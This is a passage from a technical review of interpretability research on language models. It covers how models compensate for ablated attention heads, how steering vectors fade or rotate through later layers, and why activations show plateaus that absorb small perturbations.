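By construction, this constant does no more damage on average than zeros, the mean or randomly drawn outputs. Li and Janson report that circuits chosen this way are smaller and predict better than circuits from earlier ablation methods. The method requires a separate optimization for each component, and it corrects only one of the two errors. It keeps researchers from attributing to C damage that the zeros caused, but B can still compensate when they remove A.

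### Freezing and path patching

A researcher can block that response by recording B's output in the intact run and holding B at that value while removing A. The loss is then the full 2.0. Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small with eight heads that their search method had identified as likely backups. After they removed the name movers, freezing these eight heads increased the loss by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, a figure that varied widely between runs.

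Freezing creates an unusual state too, since B's frozen output comes from a run in which A was present. Nor can it tell a backup from a counterweight. Suppose B is a counterweight that subtracts 1.4 whenever A adds 2.0, and adds nothing when A is absent. The two kinds of B then compare as follows:

| Experiment | B is a silent backup | B is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both heads in place | Heads add 2.0 | Heads add 0.6 |
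| Remove A | Lose 0.6 | Lose 0.6 |
| Remove A and freeze B | Lose 2.0 | Lose 2.0 |
| Remove B | No change | Gain 1.4 |
| Remove both | Lose 2.0 | Lose 0.6 |

Removing A gives the same result in both cases, with or without freezing. Only removing B shows whether the model has a spare source of the name.

Path patching, which Rushing and Nanda recommend as a gentler alternative, changes A's output for only one chosen receiver and leaves it unchanged for all the others. When B is a backup for A, removing A's output only from what the final output receives lowers the logit by 2.0. Removing it only from B's input leaves A's own contribution intact and makes B add 1.4. The two changes sum to the −0.6 of an ordinary ablation, so the researcher can see that B offset 1.4 of the 2.0 drop.

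The difficulty is the number of routes. If ten components follow A in sequence and each can read from all the earlier ones, a signal from A can take 1,024 routes to the output. Researchers therefore test the routes that fit their hypothesis and can miss others. In a real model, the changes also may not add up so neatly, because later layers combine them nonlinearly.

### Removing several components together

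Gong and colleagues reported that removing the name movers and the backups together in GPT-2 Small did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. It is hard to know which heads to remove together, because the model's 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and more than 10⁴³ possible sets.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this search by starting from a set of heads already known to matter. They ablate every other head twice, once with the known set in place and once without it, and rank heads by how much their effect grows. B's effect would grow from 0 to 1.4. On the names task, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. For the best method that used only the intact model, the figure was 67 percent.

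Even so, many heads near the top of the list were not true backups. Average precision, which is higher when the true backups are ranked first, was 0.56 out of 1. In a broader test, the researchers also removed other sets of heads, on the names task and on a task with repeated text. There the ranking correlated only weakly with how much repair each head did, with an average rank correlation of 0.12, though the correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases.

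The researchers also tested whether the new heads made the circuit a better model of how GPT-2 Small responds to damage. They compared how much removing the name movers changed the circuit's score with how much it changed the full model's. Adding the top eight heads cut the mismatch from 0.47 to 0.24. Heads chosen only for their large effects after the removal cut it further, to 0.18, but knocking them out changed the output differently from knocking out the known backups. A close match is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the right heads.

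Ablating more heads can do less damage. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ablated the 26 heads of the names circuit in GPT-2 Small, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. When the circuit is intact, the other 118 heads help, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the output toward the wrong name, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. The effect of ablating a group of heads therefore depends on the rest of the network, just as it does for a single head.

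Researchers who want one figure per head can use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) gives the general formula, which averages what each member adds over every possible order of joining. Start with neither head. If A joins first, it adds 2.0 and B then adds nothing. If B joins first, it adds 1.4 and A then adds 0.6. The shares are

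A = (2.0 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.3

B = (0 + 1.4) / 2 = 0.7

These shares divide the credit for the 2.0 that the two heads can supply together. A's share is 1.3, but no experiment on A produces a loss of that size, so the share can't be used to predict the effect of an ablation. The loss to expect from removing A alone is 0.6. Removing B after A adds another 1.4, which is how much B can supply in A's absence.

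With many heads, computing exact shares would require testing every set of heads. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) approximates these shares to choose heads for pruning, giving each head its own effect plus half of its interaction with every other head. This is exact for two heads but ignores interactions among three or more. In models that process images as well as text, *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reduces interactions by ablating 75 percent of the heads at a time. When the proportion ablated at a time was above half, fewer heads were enough to reproduce the model's behavior equally well.

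### Removing and restoring

A researcher can also work in the other direction. Start with a run on a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with unrelated names, copy in one component's output from the normal run, and see how much of the right answer returns. Restoring A brings back the full 2.0, because B has no name to copy from the corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the two results differ by an interaction term, which measures how far a component's effect depends on the rest of the model:

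effect of removing = effect of restoring + interaction

For A, the gap is 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6. The gap can be larger in a real model. Over 1,000 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 Small, restoring one name mover raised the logit difference by 2.575, while removing it lowered the difference by only 0.294. The head ranked first of 144 by restoration and twelfth by removal. Across all heads, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and only 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 Small was 0.92, so how much the two methods disagree depends heavily on the corrupted prompt.

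Restoration can also miss heads that matter. Some early heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and later heads use that information. Restoring an early head alone has little effect because the later heads are still working from the corrupted prompt. All nine of these early heads ranked in the top 26 by removal, but only one did by restoration.

Restoration also fails to find a backup that is completely inactive in the normal run. B's output in that run was zero, so copying it into another run restores nothing. Measurements in GPT-2 Small fit this reasoning. One backup head had little effect until the researchers removed the name movers, which raised its effect from 0.05 to 0.31. Three other heads originally listed as backups had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so they look more like additional name movers than replacements.

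Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined removal and restoration in three automatic methods for finding circuits in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They reasoned that removal misses connections when either of two is enough, and restoration misses connections when both are needed. On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, knocking out circuits found this way did more damage than knocking out circuits of the same size found by removal alone. Repeated searches also agreed more closely. With one method, two 1,000-connection circuits found from different random starts differed by about 90 fewer connections on average.

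When run in isolation, though, the combined circuits reproduced the model's normal behavior no better than the others, as the example would predict. A circuit containing A but not B supplies the full 2.0, so the usual faithfulness test, which compares the isolated circuit with the whole model, cannot reveal that B is missing. To detect B, a researcher has to remove the circuit and check what the rest of the model can still supply, which in this example would be 1.4.

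### Estimating effects from gradients

Ablating components one at a time is too slow for large models. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (replacement − normal output) · (gradient of the score)

The gradient measures how fast the score changes with small changes in the component's output. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give an estimate for every component at once.

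Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which gradient estimates miss important components. One occurs when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. A slight change then has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a full replacement might redirect the head. Their corrected method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows. For all heads together, this takes less compute than two additional runs.

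Compensation causes the other error. Suppose removing a head lowers the score by 2.0 directly and raises it by 1.9 through a later layer, so the true effect is −0.1. If the estimate of the second part is 5 percent too high, at 1.995, the estimated total is −0.005, twenty times too small. AtP\* repeats the estimate, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values. In a 12-layer model, the estimate for this head would become about 0.19, large enough for a researcher to notice the head and test it properly.

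This correction needs one backward pass per layer. In Pythia-12B it identified three neurons that the simpler method had badly underrated. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, a sign of strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so this explanation cannot apply to it. The correction helped less when averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a more selective correction, which flags heads with suspect estimates and adds a second-order term only for them.

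AtP\* still estimates the effect of an ordinary ablation, so better gradients do not solve the problem of compensation. A perfect estimate would be 0.6 for A and 0 for B. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that this target gives less weight to components when later parts compensate for their loss. They also offer a statistical check that ablates random sets of the remaining components to bound the largest effect the method has missed. But the check assumes that effects roughly add up, and compensation violates that assumption.

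Estimates that take little compute become more useful when a researcher makes them both before and after removing a component. On the names task, Gong and colleagues compared AtP\* scores with and without the name movers, and the difference identified backups almost as well as their own method did. AtP\* scores from the intact model alone reached only 67 percent.

### What a single ablation supports

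A loss of 0.6 after removing A supports the claim that the model needs A to reach its full score on these prompts, with this replacement and with B free to respond. If another kind of replacement gives a similar loss, it is less likely that the loss comes from putting the network in an abnormal state. If removing B causes no loss, the model can do without B while A is working, though B might still be able to do the job alone. Results from ablating groups of components, including the 26 latents that researchers have linked to self-correction under steering, also depend on how the rest of the network responds.

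None of these results measures how much A contributes in the intact run, and the 0.6 also includes B's response to a perturbation that doesn't occur in that run.

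## How much of an added vector survives the later layers?

When a researcher ablates an attention head, later components can supply what the head would have contributed. Steering adds a vector instead of removing something, so later layers can undo it only by writing the opposite vector. Whether they appear to do so depends heavily on how researchers compare the steered and unsteered runs.

### Three measures of the gap

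In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) tracked three quantities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 32 layers. They added vectors for concepts such as "satellites" and "betrayal" to the tokens of one sentence in a prompt, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. Let r be the residual stream in the untouched run, r′ the stream in the altered run, and v the added direction, scaled to length one. The three measures are

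cosine similarity = (r′ · r) / (|r′| |r|)

norm ratio = |r′| / |r|

projection = (r′ − r) · v

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two streams point the same way, whatever their lengths. The norm ratio compares their lengths. The projection is the part of the difference between them that still lies along the added direction.

After the injection, the cosine similarity rose back toward 1. The projection shrank exponentially, with each layer removing a roughly constant fraction of what remained. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the network actively weakens perturbations. Their evidence comes from a single model, and they plot the decay but don't report its rate or any result for the norm ratio.

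### Dilution, removal and rotation

The rising cosine is weak evidence of recovery, because residual streams tend to get longer from layer to layer. Suppose the stream has length 8. Adding a vector of length 6 at right angles to it lowers the cosine similarity to 8/√(8² + 6²) = 0.8. Twenty layers later, the model's normal outputs have lengthened the stream to 80. If no layer has responded to the vector, all of it is still there. But the cosine has risen to 80/√(80² + 6²) = 0.997 and the norm ratio has fallen from 1.25 to 1.003, as they would if the model were removing the vector.

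The projection would stay at 6 throughout. A fall from 6 to 2 would mean that the later layers' outputs had changed by 4 in the direction opposite to v. The falling projection is therefore the better evidence that something in Llama counteracts the vector.

An added vector still has less effect as the residual stream grows, because most models normalize the stream before each layer processes it. A difference of 6 therefore matters less in a stream of length 80 than in one of length 8. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes two alternating steps as a perturbation passes through the layers. Normalization shrinks the perturbation, more strongly when the stream is long, and each layer's weight matrices can then enlarge it. None of the scaling factors in these steps has to be below one, so theory alone does not determine whether a perturbation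 grows or fades.

A projection can fall even if the disturbance doesn't shrink, because later layers can turn it into other directions. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained chat models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their activations. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, they added the vectors at layer 28 and examined the resulting gap in activations at layer 41. The original vector had a cosine of only 0.44 with that gap. In a gap of length 10, about 4.4 would lie along the original direction and 9.0 at right angles to it.

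The turning was systematic enough that a single linear rule, fitted on 140 concepts, predicted the gap for new concepts with a cosine of 0.85. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa added this predicted gap, the turned version of the vector, directly at layer 41, the model reported an injection with a probability of 0.50, the same as after the ordinary injection at layer 28. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave 0.33, little more than the 0.31 for random noise. A similar rule also worked in the model before it was trained to report injections, with a cosine of 0.79, so that training can't fully explain the turning.

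To find out whether a disturbance has gone, a researcher therefore needs the length of the whole gap. This follows from two of the measures that Hahami and colleagues chose. With c for the cosine similarity and q for the norm ratio,

|r′ − r|² / |r|² = 1 + q² − 2qc

In the example, q = 1.25 and c = 0.8 give 0.5625, whose square root is 0.75, so the gap is 0.75 times the stream's length, or 6. The norm ratios and the stream's length at each layer would show how much of the decay in Llama came from removal and how much from rotation.

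A disturbance can also spread to other tokens while it fades on the ones that received it. In one test, Hahami and colleagues altered one of five sentences at layer 2. In layer 3, the last token's attention increased most toward the altered sentence in all 32 heads and every trial. Information about the change then built up at the last token. When the researchers converted that token's stream into scores partway through the model, the altered sentence scored highest 28 percent of the time at layer 4 and 72 percent by layer 20, compared with 20 percent by chance.

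The model could locate the altered sentence only when the researchers added the vector in an early layer. With injections at layers 11 to 20, it did no better than chance. Hahami and colleagues offer two explanations. The more convincing one is that too few layers remain after a late injection for attention to carry the information to the last token and for the model to turn it into an answer. The other is that the vector fades, but a vector added at layer 20 passes through fewer layers than one added at layer 2, so more of it should reach the final layer. Dilution may also contribute, because a vector of fixed size has less effect when the residual stream has a larger norm.

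### Neighboring layers that oppose each other

If later layers remove part of an added vector, the mechanism they use may also operate in undisturbed runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues took the vector that each layer adds to the stream (attention and MLP outputs together) and computed its cosine with every other layer's vector, averaged over about 100,000 tokens of text. Layers that only built on one another would have cosines of zero or above. The average between neighboring layers was about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. Layers further apart mostly added vectors that were at right angles or pointed in similar directions.

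If two neighboring layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later vector cancels a fifth of the earlier one. A cosine this far from zero is unlikely to arise by chance. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Real outputs vary along fewer dimensions, which makes larger cosines more likely, but when Patrawala and colleagues paired outputs from different tokens, the standard deviation was still only 0.033.

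Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models showed the pattern, most strongly in the first two-thirds of their layers. The other two families tested, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, did not. Researchers first saw self-repair in GPT-2, so it can evidently occur without this mechanism.

Models acquire the pattern during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict ordinary text. In published copies of OLMo 7B saved at different points in training, the pattern was missing after 5 percent of pretraining, had begun to appear by 21 percent, and strengthened until the end. Two other OLMo models developed it similarly. The pattern therefore does not come from the transformer design alone or from later training as a chatbot.

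One possible reason is that normalization removes the stream's length from each layer's input, so a layer might write more than is needed and the next might remove the excess. But Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalize in other ways and still show the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues prefer an explanation they call propose-and-reject, in which one layer writes several candidate meanings and the next removes those that do not fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the wrong ones.

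They have not tested this idea directly, but it fits where the corrections occur. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break, whose role depends on the surrounding text, triggered an average of 12.4 corrections across the layers, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Each additional 1,000 tokens of context added about one correction per token. If the idea is right, later layers might counteract a steering vector more when it does not suit the context.

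A negative cosine does not prove that one layer responds to another, because both could be reacting to the same earlier signal. Patrawala and colleagues therefore changed the earlier layer's output, a, before the next layer read it:

input to the next layer = stream before a + (1 + α)a

As α rose from −1 to 1, the cosine between the next layer's output and *a* fell almost linearly. At α = 1, which doubles *a*, the cosine was more negative than normal. At α = −1, which removes *a*, it became positive, most clearly in early layers, so the next layer wrote some of what was missing. This response damps changes in both directions and is graded, like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found after ablation.

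Patrawala and colleagues report that the damping starts to weaken relative to the size of the push when the push is very large. They put this threshold at twice the normal output in their discussion, but at α = 2, which is three times the normal output, in their appendix.

### Which directions does the next layer cancel?

The scaling test shows that the next layer opposes the earlier output as a whole. It does not show whether every part of that output shrinks equally. To find out, Patrawala and colleagues used the layer's Jacobian, a matrix J that gives the layer's response to any small change in its input. The stream carries a perturbation Δ past the layer, and the layer adds its response:

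perturbation after the layer ≈ Δ + JΔ

In some directions, called eigenvectors, the layer's response is a multiple of the perturbation, JΔ = λΔ, where λ is the eigenvalue. After the layer, the perturbation becomes (1 + λ)Δ. The layer cancels the perturbation when λ = −1, leaves it unchanged when λ = 0, and makes it 50% larger when λ = 0.5.

For the 50 directions that carried the most of the earlier layer's output, the eigenvalues formed two clusters, one near −1 and one near 0.5. Pairs of layers without the correction pattern had a single cluster at 0. So the next layer erases some parts of the earlier output and strengthens others, rather than reducing all of it evenly. These 50 directions account for only a little over 15 percent of the output's variance, so the rest could behave differently. Across all 4,096 directions, about 3,000 eigenvalues were negative, so the next layer opposes the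 earlier output in most directions, though perhaps only slightly.

A layer can erase one component of a perturbation and still leave the perturbation almost as large as before. Suppose a perturbation has a component of 3 in a direction with λ = −1, 4 in a direction with λ = 0, and 2 in a direction with λ = 0.5. The layer multiplies each component by 1 + λ, which changes them to 0, 4 and 3. The total length falls only from 5.4 to 5.0.

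An eigenvalue of −1 is also weaker evidence of full recovery than it appears, because Patrawala and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the average of J and its transpose (J with rows and columns swapped) rather than those of J itself. This average correctly gives the layer's response along the perturbation, but it leaves out anything the layer adds at right angles to it. The layer may therefore remove the perturbation in one direction and add a new one in another, which would be the kind of rotation that Fonseca Rivera and Africa measured.

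This mechanism may not explain the decay in Hahami and colleagues' experiment. Correction in ordinary runs comes mainly from the next layer. If only that layer opposed an added vector, the vector's projection would drop once and then level off, instead of shrinking at every layer. Later layers might still respond to an artificial vector in ways that their ordinary outputs do not reveal. Applying the Jacobian test to the injected vectors at each layer would help settle this.

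Patrawala and colleagues tested the preceding layer's own output, so their finding may not apply to steering vectors, which might point in directions the next layer does not correct. They suggest that correction could help explain why some engineers have had to push sparse autoencoder latents to as much as ten times their highest normal level, though dilution could also contribute. They propose steering along directions that the Jacobian shows to be uncorrected. This would be a good test, because much smaller pushes should work there if correction is the obstacle.

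### Recovery from a damaged prompt

Models can also cope with disturbances in the input text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLPs to continue number sequences such as 46, 47, 49, 52. The training sequences were all intact. They then replaced some numbers in new sequences with zeros and checked whether the models still gave the right next number.

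They also disabled heads, one layer at a time, by making each chosen head spread its attention equally over all earlier tokens. The table gives the accuracy of their 10-layer model, which has eight heads per layer. Accuracies with disabled heads are averaged over the ten layers.

| Numbers replaced by zero | All heads normal | 4 heads disabled | 6 heads disabled | 8 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
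| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Disabling heads made little difference, and Garg and Beck conclude that recovery does not depend on particular heads within a layer. But the test is fairly lenient, because an average over ten layers can hide one very important layer, the other nine layers could compensate, and a head with equal attention still passes on an average of the earlier tokens. Recovery is also limited, since accuracy drops from 95 to 23 percent as more numbers disappear.

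Garg and Beck copied activations from the intact run into the damaged run to trace where the damage has its effect. At the first layer, restoring a damaged token moved the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as replacing an undamaged one. By layers 3 and 4, replacing undamaged tokens had the larger effect, and near the final layer almost all of the effect was at the last token. Once attention has carried the effects of the damage to other tokens, restoring the damaged ones no longer helps much.

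In successful runs, the last token's cosine similarity to the intact run stayed near 0.95 at every layer, rather than dropping and then recovering. In failed runs, it fell to about 0.40 by the final layer. A number sequence is highly redundant, so the model can infer the rule from the remaining numbers without restoring the missing ones. Constant steering alters every token, so there are no unaltered tokens to rely on.

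Garg and Beck found a similar movement from damaged to undamaged tokens in five chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions, or inserted irrelevant sentences. On science questions, a simple classifier using the final layers' activations could tell damaged prompts from intact ones almost perfectly. A correct answer therefore does not imply that the model has erased the disturbance.

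The size of the disturbance also seems to matter in a way that simple damping would not explain. Garg and Beck moved the last token's activation in steps from its intact value toward its damaged value, and compared the change in the output with a prediction from the gradient. A quarter of the way, the prediction was close for both successful and failed runs. At the full distance, the error in the final layer was six to eight times larger for failed runs than for successful ones. The later layers in the failed runs had stopped responding in proportion to the disturbance, and a similar change occurs at the edge of an activation plateau.

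These results apply only indirectly to steering. The small models have no MLPs, which do most of the correction between neighboring layers in larger models. They were also trained with dropout, which exposed them to missing signals, though never to a damaged sequence. The tests on chat models damaged the questions but left the answer choices intact. One question asked which skin surface produces the most heat when rubbed, and a model could probably pick "dry palms" over wet, oiled or lotion-covered palms without understanding the question.

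### A steering test that changed no decision

The most extreme case of apparent resistance comes from medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, an open chat model with 28 layers, on 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Of these, 144 contained a hazard that called for action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model recognized 65 of the hazards and missed 79.

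The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations at layer 14 and found 3,695 latents whose activity differed between hazardous and harmless cases. In one test, they fixed the 20 most strongly associated latents at their average level in the hazards the model had recognized. In a second test, they fixed them at twice that level. Neither change corrected any of the 79 missed hazards or disrupted any of the 65 correct detections. Fixing randomly chosen latents had no effect either.

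Basu and colleagues suggest that the later layers compensated for the edit. They argue that the residual stream lets information bypass any single layer, so later layers can absorb or overwrite a change made at one point. But they edited the stream itself, so every layer above 14 read the edited version, and no unedited copy could simply bypass the change. To compensate, later layers would have to cancel the edit or use the same information from other directions in the stream. The researchers did not measure whether either happened.

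A simpler explanation is that the latents did not control the decision. More than a fifth of the autoencoder's 16,384 latents were associated with hazards, but some may have tracked writing style rather than danger to the patient. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. Labeling every physician-written case a hazard and every patient message harmless would therefore be right 80 percent of the time.

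The edit may also have been small. The researchers chose latents that separated hazardous from harmless cases, not recognized hazards from missed ones. If a latent was already about as active in the missed hazards, setting it to its average in the recognized ones would hardly change anything. Doubling the level should have produced a larger change, but the scoring could have hidden a modest effect. The scoring relied on phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". With a broader list, the model's normal detection rate rose from 45 to 73 percent.

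Basu and colleagues did change the same model's decisions by adding a different vector at layer 23, pointing from the average activation for missed hazards to the average for recognized ones. At the highest strength they tested, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and disrupted 4 of the 65 correct detections. This shows that the model can be steered, but it doesn't rule out compensation at layer 14, because the successful test used a different layer, direction and strength.

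The lack of causal influence is the more likely explanation because it requires no unmeasured response from later layers and also accounts for the random latents. Tracking the gap from layer 15 to layer 27 would test this directly. If later layers canceled the edit, the gap would start large and then shrink. If the latents had no influence on the decision, a large gap could reach the last layer without changing the answer. If the edit was too small, the gap would be small from the start.

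## Why are some nudges absorbed while others tip the model into a different state?

In language models, a small change to an activation often has almost no effect on the output, while a somewhat larger one changes the output abruptly. This differs from a layer that cancels a fixed share of every disturbance, where doubling the nudge doubles what is left of it.

### A flat response, then a jump

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated the last token's activation at an early layer of GPT-2 Small in a random direction, keeping its length fixed. They compared the next-token probabilities before and after using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation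 plateau. When they started instead from an artificial activation, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the probabilities changed as soon as the rotation began.

The comparison with artificial activations matters because the KL divergence is zero for an untouched model and can't be negative, so it starts out flat in any smooth model. But Heimersheim concedes that the comparison may show only that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations it never normally produces.

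Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real activations and measured the ordinary distance between activations after the last layer, which has no built-in flat start. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". With A and B for the two activations after the first layer, the researchers replaced A with

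A + t(B − A)

and raised t from 0 to 1. In a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters, the final activation hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was spread almost evenly over the whole path. Janiak and colleagues conclude that "very" and "in" lie in different stable regions, while "mist" and "dust" probably share one.

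Models acquire these regions during training. With random weights, the output changed almost linearly with the perturbation. The jump in output became sharper as training went on, and it was also sharper in larger models, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters. Gemma was an exception, although later work found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, repeated the experiment in GPT-2 Large and recorded every layer to find out which parts of the model produce the plateaus. Each successive layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs constant along the path, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. A version of the model without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves, so LayerNorm's rescaling is not necessary for the plateaus. The MLPs' sensitivity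 to small changes in their input spiked at the boundary.

A toy rule shows how many mild steps can produce a sharp boundary. Let x be the activation's position between A (x = 0) and B (x = 1), and suppose that each group of layers changes it to

x′ = 3x² − 2x³

A nudge to 0.3 shrinks to 0.22, then 0.12, then 0.04, while a nudge to 0.7 grows to 0.78, 0.88 and 0.96. The slope of the rule is 6x(1 − x), which is close to zero near A and B, so small differences there shrink. At the midpoint the slope is 1.5, so small differences grow. Real layers differ from one another and do not follow this formula, but the example shows why the response is not homeostasis around a single set point. The layers oppose the nudge only up to the halfway point and carry the activation the rest of the way to B beyond it, whereas a thermostat works harder the further the temperature strays.

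### Why small errors need correcting

One explanation for plateaus starts from superposition, the idea that models represent more features than their activations have dimensions. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French, that has its own direction in the activations. The directions can't all be at right angles when there are more of them than dimensions, so reading one feature picks up traces of others.

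*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A neuron that sets negative values to zero removes both false readings. But if all three features are equally active, their vectors add up to zero, and no method can tell this state from one with no active features. Packing features this tightly therefore works only if few are active at once.

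Computing with such features is harder than storing them, because each step works on slightly wrong inputs and adds errors of its own. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study networks that combine yes-or-no features. They require each feature's readout to stay close to its true value of 0 or 1:

|readout − true value| < ε

If every step tripled the error, an initial error of 0.01 would grow to 2.43 after five steps, more than the difference between yes and no. Hänni and colleagues prove that one additional layer can divide the error by a large factor if the error starts small. A network of width d that alternates computing layers with correcting layers can work with roughly d^1.5 features at every step and keep errors small over many steps.

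The correction has to remove small false readouts and keep true ones. Suppose it sets every readout below 0.5 to 0 and those above 0.5 to 1. A nudge of length 1 spread evenly over 100 inactive features, at right angles to one another, raises each readout by 0.1, and the correction removes all of it. The same nudge along just one of those features raises that readout by 1, and the correction does not remove it.

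This kind of error correction could explain the plateaus. Heimersheim and Mendel estimate that a real activation has about 100 active features out of some 20,000, so a random rotation would activate most features only slightly. However, the proofs concern simple networks without attention or a residual stream, and they assume that features are either on or off, with only a few on at once. Hänni and colleagues regard plateaus as only weak evidence that language models correct errors in this way.

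*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that artificial activations assembled from sparse autoencoder latents did not have plateaus like those around real activations. This result is harder to reconcile with error correction, which should have produced plateaus there too if the latents were the model's own features and the combinations were realistic. At least one of these assumptions is probably wrong.

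### Do feature directions get through more easily?

If models correct errors this way, a nudge along one feature should leave the plateau sooner than a nudge of the same size spread over several. Heimersheim and Mendel thought they had seen something similar, because rotating an activation toward another real activation changed the output sooner than rotating it in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim then introduced a better baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, and Heimersheim later wrote that the baseline might explain much of the difference.

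Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a test that compares each direction with mixtures of itself and another. They rotate an activation a toward a direction d at right angles to it:

rotated activation = cos θ · a + sin θ · |a| · d

Here d has length one, so the activation keeps its length. The researchers rotate the activation at an early layer and measure how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moves. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which this distance passes a threshold, set at half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses.

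They measure this angle for one direction (θ₁), for another (θ₂), and for mixtures of the two, and then fit the exponent p in

(sin θ · cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ · sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

The angle φ sets the mixture of the two directions, from only the first at 0 degrees to an even mixture at 45 and only the second at 90. At p = 2, mixtures break the plateau as easily as the pure directions do, once we account for each direction's own sensitivity. At larger p, mixtures need a bigger push.

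Suppose the two pure directions break the plateau at the same angle. For an even mixture, the equation becomes

sin θ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin θ₁

With p = 2.4, the factor is 2^0.083, or 1.06, so the sine of the angle at which the mixture breaks the plateau is about 6 percent larger than for a pure direction. If each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30 degrees, the mixture breaks it at 32 degrees. If each feature had an independent threshold, p would be infinite and the sine would be 41 percent larger.

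The table gives the exponents for Gemma 2 9B and the extra sine that each mean exponent implies for an even mixture. Contrastive directions come from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO is a method that searches for the directions with the largest downstream effect.

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra sine for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
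| Sparse autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 1% |
| Main directions of variation (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | under 1% |

The median for contrastive directions was 2.30, and five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters gave similar results. As the researchers rotated contrastive directions toward random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

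The difference between p = 2 and p = 2.3 matters for the theory. At p = 2, the response is quadratic, so it has at most as many independent special directions as the activation has dimensions and can't favor the much larger number of features that superposition requires. But the effect is small in practice. Sensitivity to individual directions differed by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure, so for an engineer, the choice of direction matters far more than whether the push is pure or mixed.

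The preference for features may be stronger than measured, because contrastive directions only approximate the features the model uses. In a small network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents of 3 to 3.4. When they tilted the directions to a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features, the exponents fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to those in language models. Even with an exponent of 3.4, an even mixture would need only 15 percent more sine than a single feature.

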